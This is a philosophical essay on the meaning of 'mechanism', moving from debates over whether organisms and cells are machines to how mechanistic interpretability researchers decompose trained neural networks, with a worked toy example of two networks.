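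Nicholson thinks philosophers overlook this kind of dependence when they treat causal mechanisms as self-contained systems. Craver requires a good explanation to account fully for its phenomenon, and Nicholson objects that biologists' explanations never do, because they take most of the organism for granted. But Craver requires an explanation to cover all the features of the phenomenon, such as how quickly opioid receptors reach the cell membrane, not everything the cell needs to stay alive. His test for components gives no reason to include such background conditions, or to include the heart in the mechanism of reading aloud. It is a mistake to infer that a mechanism's parts are independent, but Nicholson does not show that Craver infers this.

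### Organization without a maker

An explanation of how a clock keeps time can leave out how the gears got into place, because a clockmaker put them there and they don't move out of position. Nicholson complains that the new mechanists treat organisms the same way, because they say that organization matters but don't explain how an organism produces it.

In *Is the cell really a machine?*, Nicholson (2019) reviews research on the cell's architecture, its protein complexes, the transport of materials inside it and its behaviour, and argues that newer methods have undermined the machine picture in all four areas.

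Some biological structures form much as machinery does. The protein shell of a virus assembles when its pieces lock together, and it then lasts without a supply of energy. Biologists call this self-assembly. A self-organized structure, such as a whirlpool, lasts only while energy and material flow through it.

Nicholson argues that many structures inside cells, perhaps most, are self-organizing. For example, the mitotic spindle is an array of protein filaments that separates the duplicated chromosomes when a cell divides. In cross-sections of cells it looks almost like a crystal, but its filaments are constantly growing and shrinking. The Golgi complex, through which proteins pass on their way out of the cell, also depends on a flow of material. It breaks up into small vesicles if experimenters block the flow into it, and swells if they block the vesicles that normally leave it.

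These interventions support the causal claim that the flow maintains the structure. A clock, by contrast, can stop for a year and still have its gears in place. Someone who explained how the Golgi complex handles proteins but took its structure as given would miss that the protein traffic also keeps the complex in existence.

Nicholson says biologists thought of such structures as static mainly because of their methods. To see inside a cell, they had to fix, stain or dry it. This changed when they could attach fluorescent tags to molecules and watch them move in living cells.

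His complaint is fair to philosophers' general definitions, which mention organization without explaining where it comes from, but less fair to Bechtel, who wrote in 2007 about how biological mechanisms help organisms maintain themselves. Nicholson objects that Immanuel Kant introduced the idea of self-organization to show that organisms are not like machines. But a philosopher who uses "mechanism" in the causal sense can accept Kant's point and still look for the causes of self-organization.

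Bechtel and Leonardo Bich developed this approach in 2021. They distinguish production mechanisms, which do work such as building and repairing the body, from control mechanisms, which regulate that work as conditions change. In a simple example of control, a protein blocks *E. coli*'s lactose genes until lactose is present. Chirimuuta (2022) explains in *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* that Bechtel and Bich expect evolution to produce heterarchical systems more often than neat hierarchies. In a heterarchical system, components at different levels influence one another and no single component controls the rest.

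Nicholson suspected in 2012 that mechanistic explanations could not account for an organism's organization at all, because they focus on its components. Control mechanisms are a promising answer because they are components that keep the other components working. For now, this approach is more a research programme than a finished explanation of how any whole organism maintains itself.

### Functions and the ends they serve

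Nicholson considers purpose the most important difference between organisms and machines. A machine works towards the ends of its makers or users (extrinsic purposiveness), whereas an organism works to maintain itself (intrinsic purposiveness).

He illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart has the function of pumping blood because this is good for the elephant. The pump in an air conditioner has the function of circulating coolant because this helps the air conditioner work, which is good for its owner. The air conditioner as a whole therefore has a function, but the elephant does not. On this view, a part of an organism has a function if it helps maintain the organization of the whole.

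In the 1940s, the founders of cybernetics argued that some machines are as purposive as organisms. A heater with a thermostat regulates itself, and a target-seeking torpedo steers itself. Nicholson replies that similar behaviour can have very different causes. In the eighteenth century, Jacques de Vaucanson built a mechanical duck that seemed to eat grain, digest it and excrete the remains, and it influenced physiologists' debates about digestion. An examination after his death showed that someone had loaded the fake excrement before each performance.

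Nicholson adds that a switched-off thermostat still exists, whereas an organism has to keep operating to exist. The claim about organisms is too strong, because dried seeds and frozen embryos can suspend nearly all their activity and resume it later. But an active organism, unlike a thermostat, does have to keep renewing its own parts.

Reproduction is also difficult for his account. A salmon that dies after spawning has not maintained itself. Nicholson answers that parent and offspring are two instances of a single organization that maintains itself across generations. This saves the definition but makes it less clear which whole a part's function serves.

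Biologists can't use the distinction to work out what a particular part does, and Nicholson argues that they have been too ready to assume each part has a fixed job. They long thought that each protein folds into one shape, which determines what it does, as a key's shape determines which lock it opens. X-ray crystallography encouraged this idea, because researchers had to pack proteins into solid crystals to examine them.

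Nicholson cites an estimate that about half of all mammalian proteins contain a disordered stretch of more than 30 amino acids, and that as many as 25% are completely disordered. These figures are predictions based on the distinctive amino acid sequences of disordered proteins, not counts of proteins observed in cells. Many disordered proteins take on a definite shape when they bind to a target, but one called Sic1 stays unfolded even then.

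A protein with a definite shape can also have several functions. The enzyme methane monooxygenase acts on 150 substances besides methane. Other enzymes help cells to move or to transport material. What a protein does can depend on the type of cell, where the protein is in the cell and the molecules around it.

Nicholson therefore prefers to describe many protein complexes as "pleomorphic ensembles", loose associations whose members keep changing and which may last only seconds. Much of his evidence comes from complexes that carry signals. He accepts that some tasks, such as catalysis, require proteins with a definite structure, and says that not every complex is an ensemble.

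Biologists who call protein complexes machines have not usually been confused about the word "mechanism". In 1998 Bruce Alberts, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, urged young molecular biologists to view the cell as a factory full of "protein machines". His reason was that these complexes contain coordinated moving parts and that their reactions depend on one another in a fixed order. This is a claim about proteins, and Nicholson's evidence suggests that it is true of fewer of them than Alberts thought.

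The vocabulary has also been useful to opponents of evolution. Michael Behe, an advocate of intelligent design, compares systems such as the bacterial flagellum to a mousetrap, which catches nothing if any part is missing. He infers that such systems could not have evolved step by step, and supports this by quoting biologists who talk of molecular machines. Nicholson therefore thinks biologists should avoid the term when they address the public. But Behe's inference would fail even if flagella were machines in every respect, because existing parts often take on new functions as organisms evolve, so a part may have been useful before the rest of the system existed.

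### Predictable parts and re-engineering

Synthetic biologists have set up a repository of standardized biological parts, called BioBricks, that people can combine to make devices with new functions. The project depends on parts behaving much the same wherever they are used. Nicholson's evidence about gene activity shows one reason this is hard to achieve.

A cell expresses a gene when it uses the gene to make RNA and, usually, a protein. Experimenters can often trigger this by adding a substance called an inducer. They found that adding more inducer produced more of the protein, and assumed that each cell was responding by degrees, like a car when the driver presses the accelerator. But their methods required them to grind up a large number of genetically identical cells and measure the total. The same total could result from very different behaviour, as this example with 1,000 cells shows:

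| Total output | If every cell responds by degrees | If each cell is either on or off |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the maximum | 1,000 cells at 30% | 300 cells at full output, 700 at none |
| 60% of the maximum | 1,000 cells at 60% | 600 cells at full output, 400 at none |

Fluorescent reporter proteins later let researchers measure cells one at a time. According to Nicholson, most cells were either on or off. More inducer made a cell more likely to switch on but had little effect on how much it then produced. Researchers also found that nuclei in the same muscle fibre switch their genes on at different times, even though they share the same surrounding fluid. This suggests that differences between whole cells don't explain all of the variation.

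A light switch also has an all-or-nothing response, so that alone does not make a cell unlike a machine. The role of chance is a better argument for the difference, because a machine's arrangement is supposed to determine its results. Chance also matters in practice. Biologists at first dismissed the variation as "illegitimate transcription", and later called it "noise", an engineering term for unwanted disturbance. They now think it can be useful, for example because a varied population of cells is more likely to include some that survive a sudden change.

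The transport of large cargo inside cells raises a similar question. Motor proteins such as kinesin and myosin carry it along filaments, using energy from ATP. Researchers disagree about how they move:

- On the power-stroke model, breaking down ATP changes the protein's shape and thrusts it forward, much as burning fuel drives a piston.
- On the Brownian ratchet model, the protein moves because surrounding molecules constantly jostle it. ATP switches it between two states. In one, it drifts freely in either direction. In the other, it settles into the nearest of a row of lopsided energy dips, which makes a move forward much more likely than a move back.

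Nicholson reports measurements in which single myosin molecules moved anywhere from 5 to 30 nanometres per cycle of ATP breakdown, as if a piston sometimes travelled six times as far on the same fuel. Researchers have also reported kinesins with only one "leg" that still travel in one direction, although the standard account has two legs stepping past each other. Nicholson thinks the ratchet model explains these findings better, but he acknowledges that the dispute is unresolved. Defenders of the power stroke say a ratchet would be too slow and weak, and some researchers think most motor proteins combine the two.

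Even a pure ratchet would be partly machine-like, because the protein's two states have different roles and together determine the direction of travel, though not the length of each step. Nicholson also writes that molecular motors lack rotors, which is true of kinesin and myosin but not of ATP synthase. Both models describe a causal process step by step, so biologists will have a causal mechanism of transport whichever model is correct.

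None of this makes re-engineering impossible. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic copy of a natural genome into an existing cell whose own genome they had removed. Nicholson points out that this is far from building a living cell, because they needed a cell to put the genome in. Still, they replaced a very important part and the cell kept working. Nicholson also says that a self-maintaining cell built from scratch would be an organism and not a machine, so on his view engineering a living thing would not show that living things are machines.

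### Mistaken biology and confused words

Most of the errors in Nicholson's account of the cell come from mistaken beliefs and limited methods. The clearest case is the graded model of gene expression, which lasted because the available techniques could not distinguish it from the alternative. A more careful use of "mechanism" would not have helped, because both models describe causal mechanisms.

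In diagrams of cell signalling, a claim about causes can easily turn into a claim about machinery. An arrow from one protein to another may mean only that the first affects the second under some conditions. But biologists often draw these diagrams like electronic circuits, in which the connections are permanent. In 2000 the cancer researchers Douglas Hanahan and Robert Weinberg predicted that within two decades biologists would chart the complete "integrated circuit of the cell" and be able to use it to explain how genetic damage leads to cancer. Nicholson replies that the same proteins interact differently in different cells, and even in the same cell at different times. Biologists can reduce the confusion by stating the conditions under which each arrow holds.

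### Brain networks that resist division

The confusion between the two senses has also affected a debate about the brain. Silberstein and Chemero (2013), in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, respond to philosophers who say that biology has no viable alternative to mechanistic explanation. They argue that decomposition and localization define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience, which studies how large networks of neurons work together, violate both. They conclude that philosophers must either stretch mechanistic explanation to include these cases or accept them as counterexamples.

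An explanation might not need localization. Suppose, for example, that most brain regions connect only to their neighbours, but a few long connections cross the brain. A signal can then get from any region to any other in a few steps. We can explain this by the pattern of connections, without assigning a special operation to any region.

A mechanist can reply that this is still a mechanism in the causal sense, because the network's parts influence one another and are organized in a particular way. Cutting the long connections would presumably slow the signal. This reply works only if the connections represent causal influence. If they show only that two regions tend to be active together, the network summarizes correlations and does not yet describe a mechanism in either sense.

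The reply accepts the first of Silberstein and Chemero's two options, so it does not refute them. But it shows that the causal sense needs less broadening than they suggest, because many definitions of it never required localization. Ylikoski, in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization*, notes that the research strategies of decomposition and localization assume that a system is nearly decomposable. If a brain network is not, these strategies will probably fail, and so will the attempt to explain it as a machine, but it may still have a good causal explanation.

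Both sides can go wrong by mixing up the two senses of "mechanism". Critics may think that a failure of localization counts against mechanisms in general. Mechanists may defend the broad causal sense and then assume that methods suited to machines will work. The critics are not solely to blame for this confusion. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, a follow-up paper, points out that the new mechanists have often defined mechanistic explanation by localization and decomposition.

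*Getting over Atomism* instead questions whether decomposition has failed. It criticizes what it calls "holist inferences", which start from the fact that parts depend on context and on one another and conclude that the system can't be divided into functional parts. This criticism seems fair. The tongue helps with both chewing and speaking, and an anatomist can describe its role in each. A part whose role changes with context is harder to study, but it may still have a definite role in each context. Neuroscientists have to find out case by case whether brain regions are like this.

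In *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, Weiskopf (2020) accepts that psychological capacities depend on overlapping and widely distributed brain networks, which often do not behave like typical mechanisms. He thinks this makes it less likely that psychologists and neuroscientists can combine their models by matching each mental operation to a brain part. But he argues that both kinds of model may describe something real. If he is right, a psychologist's model is not merely a useful fiction just because its parts don't match brain regions.

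### The machine comparison as a research tool

Although Nicholson rejects mechanicism, he says that biology made its greatest empirical progress in the periods when mechanicists dominated it. He thinks this is because an organism's parts, considered on their own, resemble machines. A heart resembles a machine in that the rest of the body builds and maintains it, and it serves the ends of the whole animal. A physiologist can therefore learn a great deal by treating the heart as a pump, without believing that the animal is a machine.

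The comparison works less well for early embryos, whose parts have not yet become specialized. In the 1890s, the embryologist Hans Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each could develop into a complete, smaller larva, whereas half an engine does not become a smaller engine. Driesch went much too far in taking such results as evidence for vitalism, but they showed that the early embryo is not a set of parts with fixed jobs.

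Chirimuuta gives another reason why the comparison helps. People can use part of a machine without knowing how it works inside. Most programmers, for example, write in a language such as Python and ignore the machine code. Neuroscientists who compare the brain to a computer hope to ignore low-level detail in the same way. But Chirimuuta warns that brain cells may not separate processing information from staying alive as neatly as a computer separates its processing from its power supply and casing. If they do not, some of the detail that neuroscientists leave out may matter.

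Bongard and Levin (2021) object in *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* that the critics have an outdated idea of machines. As Chirimuuta reports their argument, newer machines such as deep neural networks do not have the rigid, modular structure that Nicholson regards as typical. An organism could therefore be very unlike a clock and still resemble a machine. In a later Noema essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin complains that many people who deny that living things are machines never specify which machines they mean. *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025) weighs the benefits and shortcomings of particular machine metaphors.

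This is a reasonable objection to a general claim that no machine could resemble an organism. It has less force against Nicholson's point about purpose, because a neural network does not need to rebuild its own parts to continue existing. Accepting the objection would also make the word "machine" less informative. If a machine no longer needs a stable structure, distinct roles or isolable parts, calling a cell a machine gives biologists no reason to expect that they can understand it by taking it apart.

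Chirimuuta also argues that biologists found clocks and pumps helpful as models because people already understood them, whereas nobody understands a large neural network in the same way. Comparing a cell to such a network may be more accurate, but it explains one poorly understood system by another. Von Neumann predicted something like this in the mid-twentieth century, when he said that the builders of automata would one day be as helpless before their own creations as people are before complex natural phenomena.

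## What "mechanistic" means in explanations of neural networks

Bongard and Levin used deep neural networks to argue that a machine can be quite unlike a clock. Many researchers who study these networks call their explanations mechanistic. Although engineers build neural networks and run them on computers, they do not design the part that most needs explaining, so these researchers may not mean the word in its machine sense.

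### Units, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar ones, each done by a unit, also called a neuron. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total to get its activation. One common rule turns negative totals into zero. With this rule, a unit with weights of 3 and −4 and inputs of 2 and 1 has an activation of 6 − 4 = 2. If both inputs are 1, the total is −1, so the activation is 0.

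Engineers arrange the units in layers. In a network that classifies photographs, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, each later layer receives activations from the layer before, and the last layer produces a score for each label, such as "dog" or "cat". The activations change with every photograph, but the weights stay the same unless someone trains the network further.

No engineer chooses the weights. They start out random, and a training program adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, the program works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then updates all the weights together:

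new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient measures how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. After many steps, the network may classify photographs well, although nobody specified how. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and other adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to examine one by one.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Together, these lists are called the residual stream. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of ordinary units called MLPs transform the information within each list. The heads and MLPs add their results to the lists instead of overwriting them, so each list at any layer is the sum of its starting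 numbers and everything earlier components added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this additive structure makes transformers easier to analyse, because researchers can separate each component's contribution.

### Features, circuits and ablation

A trained network can represent properties of its input, such as whether a photograph contains a curve or whether a sentence is positive. Researchers use the word "feature" both for the property and for the internal pattern that represents it. To avoid confusing the two, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophical terms "vehicle" for the pattern and "content" for the property. Another option is to use "feature" only for the pattern.

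The simplest feature would be a single neuron that responds only to one property, such as curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One possible explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so properties have to share neurons. Researchers therefore also look for features in combinations of activations, often using sparse autoencoders, which are small extra networks that re-express activations as a few patterns from a long list. Barez and colleagues define a feature as something whose activity both predicts a property and affects behaviour connected with it, so a pattern that merely accompanies curves does not count.

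A circuit is a set of connected components that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour. Chris Olah and colleagues found a well-known example in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how Olah's group started from neurons that respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. Units in the earliest layers respond to small striped patches, and later units combine these into lines and then into curves. The circuit, which the designers of InceptionV1 did not plan, spans five layers and has about 50,000 adjustable parameters.

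Ablation means removing or neutralizing a component to see how behaviour changes. For example, someone could set the activations of the curve neurons to zero and check whether the network gets worse at recognizing coins. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense.

### Hardware, architecture and learned organization

A person who calls a neural network a machine may have any of three things in mind:

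| What "machine" refers to | What determines it | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, such as processors and memory | Chip designers | How the calculations get done |
| Architecture, such as the layers and how they connect | The network's designers | Which calculations the network can do |
| Learned organization, such as the curve circuit | Training | Why the network responds as it does |

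The hardware is plainly a machine. The architecture is also a machine, though an abstract one. Engineers designed it, the connections between its parts stay fixed, and its attention heads and MLPs do different jobs.

Neither the architecture nor the chips it runs on can explain why a trained network labels a particular photograph "dog". Before training, the same architecture on the same chips gives useless answers. Engineers can train one copy of an architecture on photographs of pets and another on X-rays. The two copies differ only in their weights, so an explanation of what each copy does has to describe how training organized its weights.

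Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make a similar point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, which algorithm it uses, and how something physical carries out that algorithm. They assign both the multiplications and the chips to the third level, physical implementation. Researchers already know nearly everything there is to know formally about that level, but they usually don't know the algorithm.

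The fact that a neural network is a computer program does not show that it has a machine mechanism, because "program" is also ambiguous. The program that engineers write to run a network mostly multiplies tables of numbers. Its instructions would be the same if the weights were random, and none of them is an instruction to detect curves.

One could instead count the weights as the program. Olah has called them "in some sense a binary computer program", with the architecture as the virtual machine that runs it. This is reasonable, but programs vary in how machine-like they are. The instructions in a list-sorting program have distinct roles, whereas a program that looks up every answer in a single table has hardly any division of labour.

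Training could produce either kind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that networks sometimes memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, and sometimes learn real algorithms. Even when a network learns an algorithm, it may not be the one people expect. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if necessary. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers by waves. Researchers understood this only afterwards and could not have worked it out from the architecture.

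A trained network meets two of the conditions for a machine mechanism. Its weights and connections stay fixed while it runs, so it has a stable structure. The same input also gives the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences. (Chatbots often vary their replies because separate software picks each token at random, using the probabilities the network outputs.) However, a network with random weights also meets both conditions, so they don't show that training has produced anything machine-like. To show that, researchers have to find out whether the trained network has parts with distinct roles, and how far they can study those parts separately.

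A philosopher might object that a neural network is a mathematical object and therefore not a mechanism. Most computers have no separate physical part for each unit, and Craver requires a complete mechanistic explanation to have no gaps. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), replies that an account of a network is a mechanism sketch that leaves out the hardware on purpose, because many kinds of hardware can carry out the same computation. The hardware occasionally matters, as when someone runs a large language model on a phone. This reply seems right, but it shows only that networks can have mechanisms in a broad sense, since it would apply just as well to an untrained network.

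### What researchers say they mean

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, report that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in 2020. Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influence how a network classifies an image. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of the term:

- research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, leading from its input to its output
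- any research that describes a network's internals
- any research from a particular community, which grew up around Olah's work and AI safety
- all research on interpreting AI, especially language models

Only the first use implies a causal claim. In the third, "mechanistic" describes who wrote a paper rather than its methods, so a paper may be called mechanistic without claiming to have found a mechanism in any sense. Other researchers had already found causal structure in language models without using the label.

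Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the name to causal mechanisms, which they define very broadly as functions that turn some variables in a causal model (the causes) into others (the effects). This definition does not mention parts, let alone parts with distinct roles.

Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude much early work, including the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", some heads attend to an earlier "A" and others attend to the token after it, which helps the model predict "B". A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern, and how attending to the earlier "B" leads it to predict another "B". The stricter definition makes explanations longer, but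 it doesn't require the steps to be part of anything like a machine.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use the causal sense. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability if it is

- model-level: it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the program that picks the next token,
- ontic: it refers to real entities,
- causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, and
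- falsifiable: it makes predictions that someone can test.

They mention a system's components and how these are organized when explaining the third condition, but they don't require the components to have separate functions. A network in which every neuron contributed a little to everything the network does could meet all four conditions.

Their second condition is less clear, because they say that ontic explanations consist of "real, physical entities" but also describe neural networks as abstract rather than physical systems. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), avoids this problem by requiring only real entities "within the model". On this reading, the condition rules out explanations that mention convenient fictions. Craver and Bechtel could both accept it, because both think mechanisms are real.

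Barez and colleagues define a mechanism as the organization of a network's activations, the units that represent things, or the transformations applied to them, "that together produce a particular model behaviour". This resembles the new mechanists' minimal definition. Sharkey and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the weights and the rest of the architecture implement the mechanism and activations only interact with it. If so, a list of the features in a network's activations does not yet describe a mechanism. By Machamer, Darden and Craver's definition, it would list entities but leave out most of the activities.

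Kästner and Crook, and also Rabiza, apply the new mechanists' ideas most directly. They want to explain a trained network by its functional organization, meaning the organized activities of the components that matter to its behaviour. They also adopt the new mechanists' methods of decomposition, localization and recomposition (rebuilding a system from what one has learned about its parts). Olah's group used all three on the curve circuit. They grouped the neurons by what they respond to, traced the connections, and then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow the same design. The handmade curve detectors responded much like the originals.

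Decomposition and localization work best on systems that are fairly machine-like, so both papers come closer to the machine sense than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's does. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that decomposability is a matter of degree, and they say that only serious attempts will show how decomposable a particular network is. They therefore propose looking for machine-like organization without claiming that every network has it.

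Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. They also assume that a network "can be broken down into small, meaningful components", which still has to be shown. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates two stages that other definitions combine. Researchers first find the part of the network responsible for a behaviour, and then assign its components explanations that people can understand. The paper uses "mechanistic interpretability" only for the second stage. The separation helps because researchers could succeed at the first stage and fail at the second. They would then know where the causes are but not what each one does.

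In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, noted that the field still had no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They listed four assumptions that guide much of the research instead:

- Linear representability: features correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, which means roughly that each is a fixed proportion of activity across a set of neurons.
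- Locality: researchers can locate features and circuits in particular parts of the network.
- Sparsity: each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs.
- Compositionality: complex computations are built from simpler, modular ones.

Locality and compositionality are close to the conditions for a machine mechanism. Researchers can therefore define "mechanism" in the causal sense and then choose methods that work only if the network is organized like a machine. This is fine if they treat locality and compositionality as hypotheses. But if they take the existence of causes inside the network as evidence for these assumptions, they fall into the confusion that Nicholson complained of. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They say that as tools improve, attention is moving from what researchers can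 observe inside a network to how those observations support a mechanistic explanation.

### A compiled program or an organism

Researchers often compare explaining a network to reverse-engineering a compiled program. Programmers write source code with named variables and functions. A compiler turns this into a binary, a long series of processor instructions, and usually discards the names. Someone who has only the binary can try to reconstruct readable code from it. In 2021, a group at Anthropic that included Olah gave what Saphra and Wiegreffe call the first explicit definition of mechanistic interpretability. They described it as reverse-engineering the computations of transformers, "similar to how a programmer might try to reverse engineer complicated binaries".

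Comparing a neural network to a binary leads people to expect a lot. A binary usually comes from source code, which an investigator can recover more or less accurately. The code is also likely to have parts with separate jobs, because programmers divide up their work to keep track of it. And a patient investigator can hope to finish the analysis. None of this is guaranteed for a neural network. It has no source code for its learned behaviour, and ordinary training rewards a lower loss whether or not anyone can understand the result.

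According to Sharkey and colleagues, people generally reverse-engineer engines, software and neural networks in the same three steps: they divide the object into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. If a test fails, they revise the hypotheses or the division. This is decomposition and localization again, plus testing, and it does not require the object to have been designed. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that networks may not solve problems as people do. Image classifiers have recognized elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and fish by the fingers of the people holding them.

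Kästner and Crook prefer to compare networks to organisms, and argue that once an AI system is complex enough, researchers should study it as they would a living thing and not merely as an artefact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly write that networks "aren't built; they're grown". Researchers who think of networks this way will expect to find the parts by experiment, and will not be surprised if the parts overlap, do several jobs or have no everyday name. In Levins's terms, they will treat the network as an evolved system rather than a composed one.

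If networks are like organisms, their history may also help explain them. Simon and colleagues hope that mechanistic interpretability can be the "biology of deep learning", and that a mathematical theory of training can do for it what the theory of evolution did for biology. For example, a classifier might rely on fingers to identify fish because many of the fish photographs it was trained on show someone holding up a catch.

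But a trained network, unlike an organism, can sit unused on a disk for years without its weights changing. It is also much easier to study. Kästner and Crook point out that researchers with full access to a network know its architecture, its training data and all its weights. They can make any intervention they like with complete precision and even design networks that are easier to investigate, whereas neuroscientists can do none of this with a brain.

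Comparing networks to organisms does not settle which sense of "mechanism" applies. Bechtel and Richardson, whose account of discovery Kästner and Crook draw on, modelled mechanistic explanation in biology on how people understand machines. A researcher who borrows biologists' methods may therefore also expect to find machine-like parts.

### Is there one correct way to divide a network?

Plato compared dividing things into their natural kinds to carving an animal at its joints. Sharkey and colleagues regard how best to carve a neural network "at its joints" as a central unsolved problem. Dividing it into the components of its architecture, the obvious method, does not work well because neurons and attention heads are often polysemantic, and some representations seem to extend over several layers.

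Sparse autoencoders provide other divisions, but these depend partly on the researcher's choices. A researcher might find one feature for cats with a short list of patterns, but separate features for Siamese cats, Persian cats and Maine Coons with a longer one. Researchers call this feature splitting, and many see it as a sign that they have not yet found the network's true features.

Williams and colleagues reply that it is a problem only if a network has "One True Decomposition", and they see no good reason to assume this. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules. A neuron's firing is a simple activity in one mechanism, but it also has its own mechanism, which involves ion channels opening and closing, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several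 models that divide it in different ways. They would judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, so the best one for controlling a network's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a single "ur-explanation", an ideal explanation of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They count a proposed explanation as behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and as explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. For example, two programs may sort every list correctly by different methods, and one would have to stop them halfway to tell them apart. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think a network can have many good explanations, and that which is best depends on the interpreter's concepts and purposes. They approvingly quote a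 remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision".

Williams and colleagues seem right that a general feature for cats and a specific one for Siamese cats don't conflict, any more than "limb" and "arm" do. It is also risky to assume that a successful division is the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction in a language model's activations that researchers can use to make the model more or less likely to refuse requests. The model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has found.

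But pluralism does not make every decomposition acceptable. If two decompositions predict different results for the same ablation, at least one is wrong, whatever the researchers' purposes. A decomposition must also do more than predict interventions correctly, since Franklin-Hall's division of a nerve cell into four equal lengths passed the causal tests but explained very little.

The two sides may disagree less than the talk of carving networks at their joints suggests. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals, a standard a pluralist could accept. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability researchers are sometimes already pluralists.

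The remaining disagreement is partly empirical. A clock has an obvious best division because someone made its gears separately, and a binary has one if its source code was well organized. Nobody made the parts of a trained network separately, but one division could still stand out if the network is nearly decomposable in Herbert Simon's sense, with strong interactions within groups of components and weak ones between them. Researchers using different methods would then tend to find the same groups. If the interactions are about equally strong throughout, several divisions may work equally well, or none may work.

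## Whether trained networks divide into parts as machines do

Whether a trained network is machine-like can depend on what one counts as its parts. Two tiny networks illustrate this, each with two inputs (x1 and x2), two hidden units (h1 and h2) and two outputs (y1 and y2). To keep the arithmetic simple, each unit outputs the sum of its weighted inputs, even when that sum is negative.

Network A passes its inputs straight through:

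- h1 = x1 and h2 = x2
- y1 = h1 and y2 = h2

Network B mixes them and then unmixes them:

- h1 = 0.6x1 + 0.8x2 and h2 = −0.8x1 + 0.6x2
- y1 = 0.6h1 − 0.8h2 and y2 = 0.8h1 + 0.6h2

Both networks return whatever they receive. If the inputs are (1, 1), for example, B's hidden units are 1.4 and −0.2, and its outputs are 0.84 + 0.16 = 1 and 1.12 − 0.12 = 1. Only an intervention can tell the two networks apart:

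| Intervention, with inputs (1, 1) | Outputs of A | Outputs of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Set h1 to zero | (0, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Remove the direction (0.6, −0.8) from the hidden units | (1.12, 0.84) | (0, 1) |

For the last row, we treat the values of B's hidden units as a point on a plane, here (1.4, −0.2). Increasing x1 moves the point in the direction (0.6, −0.8), and increasing x2 moves it at right angles to that, in the direction (0.8, 0.6). To remove the first direction, we calculate how far the point lies along it (1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1) and move the point back that distance, to (0.8, 0.6). B then produces the outputs (0, 1). It loses its first input and keeps its second, just as A does when h1 is zero.

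Every step in B is causal, and anyone who knows the weights can predict the effect of any intervention. But B's units are not machine-like, because each carries some of both inputs and affects both outputs. The machine-like parts are B's directions, each of which has its own job, and ablating only units would not reveal them.

Which part is the right one also depends on the behaviour being explained. If we cared only about the quantity 0.6y1 + 0.8y2, the unit h1 would be the right part after all, because it always equals that quantity. Real networks also give some units a special status. If B turned negative totals into zero, h2 would change from −0.2 to 0 and the outputs would be (0.84, 1.12), so B would no longer work. A rule that acts on one unit at a time gives researchers some reason to study single units. The residual stream of a transformer has no such rule, so there is less reason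 to expect each number in it to mean something.

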